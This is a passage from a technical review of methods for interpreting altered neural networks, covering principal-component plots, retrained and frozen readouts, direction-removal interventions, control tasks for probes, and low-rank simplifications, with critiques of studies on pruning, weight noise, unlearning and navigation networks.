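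The choice of plane can also create a false loss of separation. If a researcher picks the plane in which the intact network's inputs look furthest apart, some of that separation is due to chance and won't recur in new trials. The inputs will therefore tend to look less separated in that plane after the network is altered, even if the alteration had no effect. Plotting new trials from the intact network in the same plane shows how large a drop to expect from chance alone.

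### The network's own readout

A decoder can accurately separate hidden states using a difference that the network doesn't use. To check whether the network uses it, the researcher keeps the original readout weights, measures how well the output separates the inputs, and compares the result with that of a new readout trained on the altered states. If only the new readout succeeds, the difference survives, but the perturbation moved it, rescaled it, or buried it under noise that the original readout picks up. If both fail, the difference may be gone. If only the original readout succeeds, something went wrong in training the new one, because an output can't distinguish inputs whose hidden states are alike.

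Punglia and colleagues made this comparison with decoders instead of a network's own readout. They edited the hidden states of four language models by removing the directions that best distinguished one language's average from another's. Decoders trained on the original states fell to 24–36% accuracy on the edited states at selected layers in three models, although one in the fourth model stayed at 95%. New decoders trained on the edited states stayed above 99.7% in all four models.

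Studies of forgetting make the same comparison on whole networks. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) defines two kinds of forgetting in networks that learn a series of tasks. Forgetting is shallow if the network's own output fails on an old task, and deep if a new linear decoder fails too. Storing and replaying a few old examples was enough to prevent most deep forgetting, while preventing shallow forgetting required far more examples. In the paper's theory, whatever remains of an old class that the network is no longer trained on lies outside the space spanned by the current class means. The leading components of a well-trained network largely coincide with that space, so a plot fitted to the current classes would miss what remains of the old ones.

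A retrained readout can succeed even if the network has preserved nothing about a task, because the readout can learn the task itself. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested methods meant to make image classifiers forget a class. With one method, the network's output never identified the forgotten class, while a new linear readout identified it 92% of the time. But a new readout also reached 77% on a network trained without that class, using only general visual features, so only the gap between 77% and 92% is evidence that the first network had kept information specific to the class. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) gives another sign that readouts can learn the task. After a network had dropped to 0% on its first task, a new output layer brought it back to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original 54.8%. A readout from an early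 layer reached 66.9%, which is more than the network had ever scored and so can't be a measure of what survived.

Retrained readouts can also reveal damage to the hidden states as well as the output, as they did for one of the forgetting methods in *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026). That method left a network that correctly classified only about 28% of images from the classes it was supposed to keep. A new linear readout did no better, at 24%, whereas the comparison network reached 98%.

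To separate rescaling from movement, a researcher can first correct only the size and average level of the activity, leaving the learned weights unchanged. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, did this to image classifiers after removing most of their connections. Pruning reduced the variance of the activity at each layer, but the layers still divided by the old, larger standard deviation, so the reductions compounded. If each layer keeps 90% of the variance, only 7% remains after 25 layers. One small network with 90% of its weights removed gave over 99% of images the same label. In a much larger network with 80% of its weights removed, remeasuring the averages and variances on a few thousand images raised accuracy from under 4.1% to 78.9%.

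Saikumar and Varghese describe the collapsed networks as unable to distinguish inputs, but the networks recovered without retraining, so the remaining connections could still carry the distinctions. This doesn't prove that the last hidden layer contained them before the correction, because the correction acted at every layer and rectifying units may have erased small differences before they reached the last one. The small network also recovered only from 12% to 49%, against 92% before pruning. A follow-up, *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026), notes that heavy pruning can leave some channels with almost no variance while others stay active, so one correction for a whole layer doesn't suit them all. Rescaling can't restore differences in a channel whose activity is exactly constant.

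### Removing, clamping and swapping directions

A working readout shows that some difference reaches the output, but not which one. When the weights are known, the researcher can start by multiplying δ by the readout matrix, and by the recurrent weights for later steps. In recordings from two brain areas, the researcher has to estimate the connecting weights. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) explains how to fit a map between the areas that passes through only a few dimensions. In the fitted map, activity in the first area's remaining "private dimensions" has no effect on the second area. The method is correlational, so it suggests which differences the second area could use but doesn't show that the area uses them.

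An intervention can test whether the network uses the difference between two inputs along a direction v in its hidden state. The researcher changes the hidden state h while the network is running and observes the output. If v has unit length, the researcher can remove it by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. Clamping holds the state's position along v at a fixed value, as Hawes and Nolan did with components in their navigation network. Swapping gives a trial with one input the value along v that the other input produces. If swapping reverses the output and an equally large change in a random direction doesn't, the network uses the difference along v.

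The effect of removing a coordinate is hard to interpret, because the same information may exist elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a binary variable y appears in both coordinates of h = (y, y), and a decoder reads the first. Removing the first coordinate disables that decoder, but a new one can read y from the second. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it reads the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y, because y was available throughout.

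Jiang studied networks that tracked properties such as the nesting depth of brackets. In every case he checked, a new decoder recovered the original accuracy after he removed a single direction. He then removed one decoder direction after another until no linear decoder beat chance, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the decoder directions eliminated 71% and 89% of the accuracy, while removing random directions eliminated under 3%. In one case, removing a single direction had barely affected accuracy because the activity varied no more along that direction than along a random one.

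A more basic objection to interventions is that they can create hidden states that the network never produces on its own, and we may learn little from its response to such states about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the states for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at its top edge gives a new state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The researchers also found that three widely used intervention methods moved states away from their natural distribution in practice.

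Some of these departures do no harm, for example when the later weights are insensitive to the direction of the change. Others can activate normally inactive pathways, so the output may change as the researcher predicted but through a route the network doesn't ordinarily use. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure matters depends on the claim. It is a serious problem for a claim about mechanism and a smaller one for a claim that the output is sensitive to a direction.

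Clamping is riskier when the inputs are well separated. Removing the difference between two inputs usually puts both halfway between their class means, d′/2 standard deviations from each. Many natural states lie at that point when d′ is 2, but almost certainly none do when d′ is 10 and the point is 5 standard deviations from either mean. Swapping in values from real trials keeps the state within its natural range along that direction, although the swapped values may not fit with the rest of the activity. The size of the departure from natural activity can be judged by measuring the distance between edited and natural states in the full space and comparing it with the usual distance between two natural samples.

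### Control tasks

Shuffled labels show what a decoder scores by chance, but not whether it has memorised which input gets which label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this in language models. Each word is given a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a decoder can succeed on new sentences only by learning the labels word by word. A decoder's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Linear decoders were more selective at identifying parts of speech than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

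How a decoder is tested matters when a researcher claims that the hidden state represents a rule. If eight inputs produce states that span seven dimensions, a linear decoder can separate the four high-rate inputs from the four low-rate ones on new trials, but with little enough noise it can learn any other division of the eight equally well. Its success would show that the inputs are separable, but not that the network represents rate. A stronger test of the rule is to train the decoder on some of the inputs and test it on the others.

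*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, which takes the decoder's effort into account. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objected to control tasks because hidden states may themselves contain what the task needs, such as the identity of each word. Its own method scored 74% on a control task, so low selectivity doesn't always mean that the decoder learned the task itself.

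Recent controls account better for structure in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained decoders to predict which of a language model's hidden states would work when transplanted. Earlier states worked more often, so a decoder could have scored well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and the decoders trained on the real labels did better in all 50 combinations of task and layer in the main analysis. For trajectories, shuffling labels within each time step controls for time in the same way.

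An untrained network is another useful baseline. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed points from a flat square through networks with random weights. With about 100 units, a linear decoder could recover the points' positions almost perfectly, although a plot of the first two components showed the square folded over itself. The decoder's success showed that the position information was present, but it wasn't evidence that the network had learned to represent position.

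### Patterns of results

The percentages in the examples are accuracies on new trials, in the order of the first three columns. In cases A and B, unless the table shows otherwise, the readout lies almost along w, with a weight of 0.1 on the amplified direction a. The noise in case B is Gaussian and equal for both inputs, so a nonlinear decoder can't improve on the linear one.

| New decoder, all units | New decoder, two refitted components | Frozen readout | Conclusion | Example |
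|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Chance | High | The plot omits a difference that still reaches the output | Case A with the readout exactly along w: 92%, 50%, 92% |
| High | Chance | Reduced | The plot omits the difference, and the old readout picks up amplified noise | Case A: 92%, 50%, 79% |
| High | High | Low | The difference has moved away from the old readout | Rotation by 80° with the readout along w: 92%, 92%, 60% |
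| Near chance, linear or nonlinear | Chance | Near chance | The inputs are no longer separable at this level of noise | Case B: 54%, 50%, 52% |
| Linear near chance, nonlinear high | Varies | Near chance if linear | The difference survives in a form that linear readers can't use | Exclusive-or clusters |
| Near chance | Any | High | The decoder is at fault | Too few trials or too strong a penalty |

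## Studies of altered networks, read with these checks

### Weight noise in image classifiers

In *Learned adaptive properties for mitigation of weight perturbations in embedded spiking networks*, Luca, Xiao and colleagues (2026) altered connections and plotted principal components in the same networks. They wanted to keep analog chips working when age or radiation changes the stored weights. The chips run spiking networks, in which each unit builds voltage from its inputs, sends a pulse when the voltage crosses a threshold, and then resets.

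The networks sorted small photographs into ten classes, with 32 time steps for each photograph. Some were purely feedforward, and others also had recurrent connections. The researchers added noise in proportion to the size of each weight:

new weight = w + c |w| φ

Here φ is a random number from a standard bell curve, and c is the noise level, from 0 to 1. At c = 1, about one weight in six changes sign. They drew fresh noise for each trial and kept it fixed throughout the trial.

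One version of each network was trained with this noise. In another, every unit also received a signal proportional to the noise level and learned how far to shift its threshold or time constant in response. This adaptation restored much of the lost accuracy in recurrent networks but did little for feedforward ones. Feedforward networks trained with noise never exceeded 50% accuracy at noise levels above 0.3 (chance is 10%).

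To see what the adaptation did, the researchers plotted the first two principal components of the voltages in the last spiking layer for 50 photographs from five classes. In the feedforward networks, the trajectories spread out evenly in all directions, and no straight line separated the classes. This was true even of the baseline network, which had no noise. Yet the baseline classified photographs about as well as a control network that had the adjustable units but never trained with noise, and Luca and colleagues report high accuracy for that control when tested without noise. Information about the class must therefore have reached the output in a form that the two components didn't show. The overlap in the noisy feedforward networks is thus no evidence that noise destroyed that information.

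Plotting voltages below the threshold may have added to the overlap, since the output layer instead receives pulses and adds them up over time. A unit that has just fired resets to zero, which is also the voltage of a unit that has received no input. Two photographs could therefore differ strongly in the pulses they cause and much less in the voltages at any one moment.

The results were clearer for the recurrent networks. In the baseline network, trajectories moved smoothly to a different final region for each class. After training with noise, they were less smooth and ended in similar places for different photographs. The final location for a given class also shifted as the noise level rose. With adaptation, the classes again ended in different places, and those places changed little with the noise level. Luca and colleagues conclude that class trajectories are hard to separate in the noisy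 network, and they suggest that activity irrelevant to the task mainly drives the network at high noise levels.

That suggestion also describes case A in the ten-unit network, where the plot showed irrelevant activity but the best linear decoder was still right on 92% of trials. Luca and colleagues report no decoder trained on the full hidden state, so we can't tell from their plot whether separability was really lost or the result is like case A. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a loss than it would be with a frozen readout, because this readout was trained along with the noisy weights.

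But the readout also had to work for every new draw of the noise, which is harder than reading one altered network. Suppose two classes differ by 2 along some direction, and each draw shifts the hidden state along that direction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The other noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. Across draws, d-prime is 0.20 and the best linear decoder is 54% accurate. Within a single draw, d-prime is 2.83 and accuracy is 92%. A chip whose weights have drifted is a single draw, so recalibrating the readout on that chip might recover much of the lost accuracy. Training a new decoder on all the units for each of several fixed draws would test this.

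It is also unclear whether the trials share axes, because the paper describes its method as "per-trial PCA". If PCA was fitted separately to each photograph, the final locations of different trials aren't comparable. But the trajectories start near the origin, which suggests shared axes. Separate fits would centre each path on its own average, so the origin would lie somewhere in the middle of the path.

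### Overlap that probably reflects a loss

In some networks, the mechanism gives good reason to believe the overlap is real. Asabuki, Kokate and Fukai (2022), in *Neural circuit mechanisms of hierarchical sequence learning tested on large-scale recording data*, trained a network on two repeating sequences of spike patterns, A-E-B and C-E-D. Pattern E is identical in both, so the hidden state during E can differ between the two sequences only if the network retains a trace of the preceding pattern.

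Each model neuron has a dendrite, which collects input, and a soma, which produces output. A gate between the two lets more or less activity through, depending on the other neurons' activity. After training without labels, the network had one group of neurons for each sequence that responded to E only in that sequence. In a plot of the first three components, the trajectories for the two sequences were completely separate.

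The researchers then fixed the gates, either from the start of training or only after it. In both cases the two trajectories almost overlapped during E. When they instead shuffled the learned recurrent connections, the trajectories fluctuated so much that they were hard to tell apart.

Fixing the gates very likely erased the difference. In this version of the model, recurrent connections act only through the gates, apart from an inhibition that depends on the neurons' total activity and so carries little information about which pattern came before. The somatic voltage has a time constant of 15 milliseconds and E lasts 100 milliseconds, so with fixed gates, a difference left over from A or C would shrink to about 0.1% of its size by the end of E. Asabuki and colleagues also found that a network trained with constant gates failed to distinguish between E in the two sequences.

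The shuffled network is harder to judge, because fluctuations that blur three components may be weak in others. The researchers measured the mutual information between the network's responses and the sequence labels in a separate test of its tolerance to small shifts in spike timing, but they don't report it for the shuffled network, where it would have been useful.

The trajectories for the two sequences also overlapped before training. The hidden states probably differed despite this overlap, because A and C are different inputs and random input weights would normally map them to different states.

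*Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (Krause, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reported a more abrupt collapse. The networks had 100 noisy units and received two sensory signals and a context input that selected one of the signals. The task was to add up the selected signal over time and report whether its average was positive or negative. Trajectories started near the centre of the plot and ended on the right for positive and on the left for negative.

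The researchers rebuilt one network's recurrent weights from its strongest modes. With 60 modes, the trajectories in one context closely matched the originals, but with 61, the trajectories for both answers went to the left endpoint and the output error rose sharply. The extra mode changed the dynamics only slightly, but the change was in the region where trajectories begin, and nothing later in the trial corrected it.

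The jump in output error confirms that the readout no longer received the right answer. The inputs may still have been distinguishable, since the two signals kept pushing the activity in opposite directions until the end of the trial. Only a decoder trained on all the units could determine whether they were, and Krause and colleagues don't report one. Their example also shows that testing a perturbation at only one strength can mislead. A researcher who tried only 61 modes would have concluded that these trials require more than 61, although 60 were enough.

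### Steering a network through two components

Hawes and Nolan's navigation network provides the best evidence among these studies that a component plot can show what a network uses. Their main example network had 512 hidden units and had to stop in a reward zone on a virtual track. A cue marked the zone on only half of the training trials.

The first two components formed a loop that corresponded to positions on the track. The loop was similar with and without the cue and at different speeds. A decoder given only those two components located the agent accurately in new simulations.

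To find out whether the network used this loop, the researchers held the first two components fixed at every time step, which affected both the output and the next hidden state. They tested 100 settings. When the values were typical of a place far from the reward zone, the agent didn't stop anywhere on the track. When the values were typical of the zone or the stretch just before it, the agent stopped everywhere.

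The agent stopped in response to the cue only when the researchers held the two components at values from near the reward zone. If altered connections made positions near and far from the zone overlap in this plot, the agent would therefore very probably lose its ability to stop selectively.

The same method showed how much the plot left out. Hawes and Nolan held all but the leading components at their average values and counted how many the agent needed. The first four were enough to track location, though decoding was slightly worse and the agent earned fewer rewards. It needed 15 components to earn over 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 at speeds that had not occurred in training.

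Variance was a poor guide to which components mattered. Clamping component 1, 2 or 4 to its average disrupted both location decoding and behaviour, but clamping component 3 mattered only at unfamiliar speeds. Component 6 accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. This had little effect on location decoding, so the network still carried the agent's location but could no longer use it to stop correctly.

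Clamping component 6 left the activity on its usual loop and single units within their normal range, so it didn't push the network into unnatural states. Multiplying all the recurrent weights by 1.1 drove the activity far outside the loop, so the poor performance after that change is much harder to interpret.

They also found that a unit's weight in a component is a poor indicator of its influence. They could predictably shift where the agent stopped by manipulating fewer than 2% of the units if they chose those units by their measured effect on behaviour, but they needed larger groups if they chose by weight in the components.

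The location decoder used activity that had been reduced with PCA. This is a suitable way to test whether a few components are enough to locate the agent, but it can't show whether a network with altered connections has lost its location signal, because the signal could have moved to components that were discarded.

### What weak connections contribute

This limit matters when Hawes and Nolan reduce the rank of the recurrent weights. The two strongest modes drive activity along directions that closely match the first two components, which may explain why keeping five modes preserved much of the loop. With five modes, a decoder still recovered location from the first two components with an R² above 0.65, and on uncued trials the agent's first stops were in the reward zone. It then stopped too many more times beyond the zone, which a plot of the loop would not show.

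Unfamiliar speeds exposed a larger weakness. At half the usual speed, networks cut to 128 modes earned no rewards on uncued trials and either overshot the zone or never stopped. At double speed, some low-rank networks seemed to do better than at the usual speed, but their first stops still came too early, an error that a score based only on rewards would not show.

The researchers traced the weakness to a missing correction. They let the agent move at a constant speed and then changed the speed for one time step. In the intact network, this pushed the activity in the two leading modes away from the value for the agent's true location, and the next step brought it back. When they cut the network to two modes just before that step, the error remained. Keeping four modes reduced the error, but the network needed more than 224 to match the intact one.

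They also removed connections between modes and tested the agent at half speed. Removing the feedback of mode 1 or mode 2 onto itself reduced uncued rewards to zero. Removing the input from later modes to either of these two modes had the same effect, although each of those connections was weak. Removing the input to later modes left uncued rewards above 99%.

A second task, in a two-dimensional maze, gave similar results. The first two components explained 66% of the variance. With 64 modes, the agent earned as many rewards as the intact agent, but it took less efficient routes, and the R² for decoding its location stayed below 0.7.

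Krause and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that much of a trained network's connectivity plays no part in its task. When they ranked the modes by strength, however, 88 of 100 were necessary for the decision task and 86 for a second task, producing sine waves. They counted performance as intact if the error was at most four times that of the full network. So many modes were necessary even though fewer than ten components accounted for over 95% of the variance in the activity. They suspected that strength was the wrong way to rank connections, so they looked instead for directions that affect the network's next step.

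Let r be the list of the units' current outputs, so that Wr is the recurrent input they receive. Preventing the weights from writing activity along a direction a changes W to

W − a(aᵀW)

and moves the next state by an amount proportional to |a·(Wr)|. This is largest when a points along Wr itself. Krause and colleagues found the most influential directions at more than 100 points along the average trajectories, weighted each by its effect, and used singular value decomposition to combine them into a ranked list of "operative dimensions". In effect, these are the principal components of the recurrent input, without centring. Only 15 were enough for the decision task and 29 for the sine waves. When they restricted the directions that the weights read from instead, the numbers were 27 and 41.

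PCA therefore worked well once the researchers applied it to the input that drives the network instead of to the weights. This also means that the 224 modes in the navigation network are an upper limit on the number of directions it needs, because Hawes and Nolan ranked modes by strength. With a better ranking, far fewer modes might be enough.

The weak modes still matter, because removing their input to the leading modes stopped the agent from earning uncued rewards. The two studies also differ in that Krause and colleagues tested their networks under the conditions used in training, whereas the navigation network needed extra modes most at new speeds. In Krause and colleagues' networks, operative dimensions found in one context worked poorly in the other, so a set chosen for familiar conditions may omit dimensions the network needs in others.

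Language models show the same gap between concentration and importance. *Q-First* (2026) studied attention's query and key weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and reports a stable rank of 47.6 out of a possible 1,024. Stable rank is the sum of the squared mode strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so, like the participation ratio, it measures concentration. Keeping only 48 modes raised the model's prediction error by 1.92 bits per byte of text, and keeping 512 still raised it by 0.15 bits. Keeping 99% of the total squared strength took 918 modes.

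### Activity that a decoder can read but behaviour ignores

A more demanding test of a low-dimensional description is to predict the effect of changing the connections before changing them. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, did this with networks of 50 units that judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a context cue. The first eight principal components explained 97.9% of the variance.

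They fitted a small circuit of eight nodes to the network's activity and output. Two nodes stood for the contexts, two for the colours, two for the directions of motion and two for the choices. If x is the activity of the nodes and y that of the network, the model is

y = Qx

where each column of Q is the pattern of unit activity that corresponds to one node. Unlike ordinary PCA, the method also fits connections between the nodes, and these have to generate the activity over time and produce the right choices. In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature.

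The circuit's connection from node j to node i corresponds to a rank-one pattern in the large network's weights, qᵢqⱼᵀ, where qᵢ and qⱼ are columns of Q. Langdon and Engel could therefore translate a change to one connection in the circuit into a change to the large network's whole weight matrix. The circuit predicted that weakening the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes would let colour influence choices when only motion should count, and that weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice would make right-hand choices rarer in the colour context. Both changes had the predicted effects in the large network.

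The fit used only activity and output, so the researchers could also check it against the weights. They projected the large network's recurrent weights onto the eight patterns, and the result correlated at 0.89 with the connections they had inferred.

Two valid projections of the same network's activity also gave different results. Along the circuit's motion axis, the trajectories for different motions drew together when colour was relevant. But along an axis obtained by training a linear decoder to read motion, they stayed just as far apart as when motion was relevant. The hidden state therefore still carried the motion signal, despite the overlap on the circuit's axis.

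Langdon and Engel added activity along each axis in turn to see which affected behaviour. Adding activity along the circuit's motion axis shifted the network's choices on motion trials, but adding the same amount along the decoder's axis had little effect. They conclude that the decoder's greater accuracy came with a loss of behavioural relevance.

The test may be slightly biased against the decoder, because the decoder's weights can point well away from δ, the measured difference in average activity between the two motions. Adding activity along those weights therefore doesn't imitate a real change in motion. Adding δ instead would better test whether the network uses what the decoder reads.

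Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the same task also gave different results depending on the axes used. Along the fitted circuit's axes, the irrelevant feature was suppressed, and these axes accounted for 11.0% of the variance in one monkey and 7.0% in the other. When the researchers removed the connections between nodes from the model, they found axes with much less suppression, which accounted for only 0.6% and 1.1%. On trials where the two features called for different choices, the irrelevant one was less suppressed when the monkeys made mistakes. This is consistent with the fitted circuit, but the researchers couldn't test it by shifting the recorded neurons' activity along either set of axes.

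### Simplified networks in unfamiliar conditions

Keeping only the leading directions can also lead to overconfidence about how a network handles new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that learned to close brackets in the right order. The training examples used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

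The researchers applied singular value decomposition to the queries and keys of the second attention layer, kept only the leading directions and ran the rest of the network as before. This amounts to reducing the rank of the weights that produce the queries and keys. With four directions, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on arrangements of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

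The original network was right about 75% of the time when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, but a version with eight directions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The leading directions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and to miss finer differences that the original used on unfamiliar examples. Friedman and colleagues relate this to Lampinen and colleagues' finding that an important feature can have little variance.

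A simplified version of a network can overstate how well the original performs. When the researchers made each token attend only to its highest-scoring match, instead of spreading its attention, the simplified network slightly outperformed the original on deep nesting.

They found a milder version of the problem in larger networks that had learned to predict the next character of Java code. It was clearest when the next character belonged to a name repeated from earlier in the program. After one attention head was reduced from 64 directions to 16, the network matched the original's predictions in 75% of these cases in Java, but in as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. The head appeared to find an earlier occurrence of the same text and copy what came next, which requires precise matching. The gap between Java and the unseen languages was smaller for spaces and common keywords,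 and there was no gap for more deeply nested Java code.

All of these networks were small, and the researchers simplified one part at a time. Even so, the results show that the usual check of accuracy against the number of components can mislead a researcher who tests only new trials of a familiar kind. The researcher may find that four directions are enough for those trials and discard others that the network needs for different kinds.

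A simplified model can also match a network's outputs closely yet miss the most important part of the network's behaviour. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained linear models to imitate neural networks. Some matched the networks' predictions closely but did not reproduce the accuracy gains that made the networks better than simpler models. In several cases, the imitations did substantially worse than linear models trained directly on the data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the faithfulness of simplified models as an open problem, and asks whether finding no "deception circuits" in such a model would justify calling the original safe.

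One reason for these failures is that new inputs can turn the directions a network uses. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied this in language models. Let M be the average of hhᵀ over hidden states h, which is the covariance matrix if the states have an average of zero. Let P be the projection onto its r leading eigenvectors. They show that

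‖P_new − P_old‖ ≤ (2/γ) ‖M_new − M_old‖

where γ is the gap between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of the old matrix, and the double bars measure the overall size of a matrix. The inequality depends only on the two matrices, so it holds equally well when altered connections, and not new inputs, cause the change.

For a component plot, γ is the difference in variance between the last plotted component and the first omitted one. In the intact ten-unit network, γ is 1 for a one-component plot, so the inequality limits how far a small change can turn the axis. For a two-component plot, γ is 0 and the inequality sets no limit.

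Lim and colleagues used this result to repair sparse autoencoders, whose learned directions fit the inputs they were trained on. Their method rotates those directions towards the ones the model uses on new inputs, then adjusts them further. In several language models, the repaired autoencoders captured the causes of the model's behaviour at least as well as fully retrained ones. The repair needs examples of the new inputs, so it cannot help predict what a network will do before those inputs arrive.

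In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks in which several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers on new kinds of input. They successfully predicted which rule each network would follow from its attention patterns on familiar inputs alone. But when they disabled those patterns, they found that some of the patterns had been suppressing the rule they predicted.
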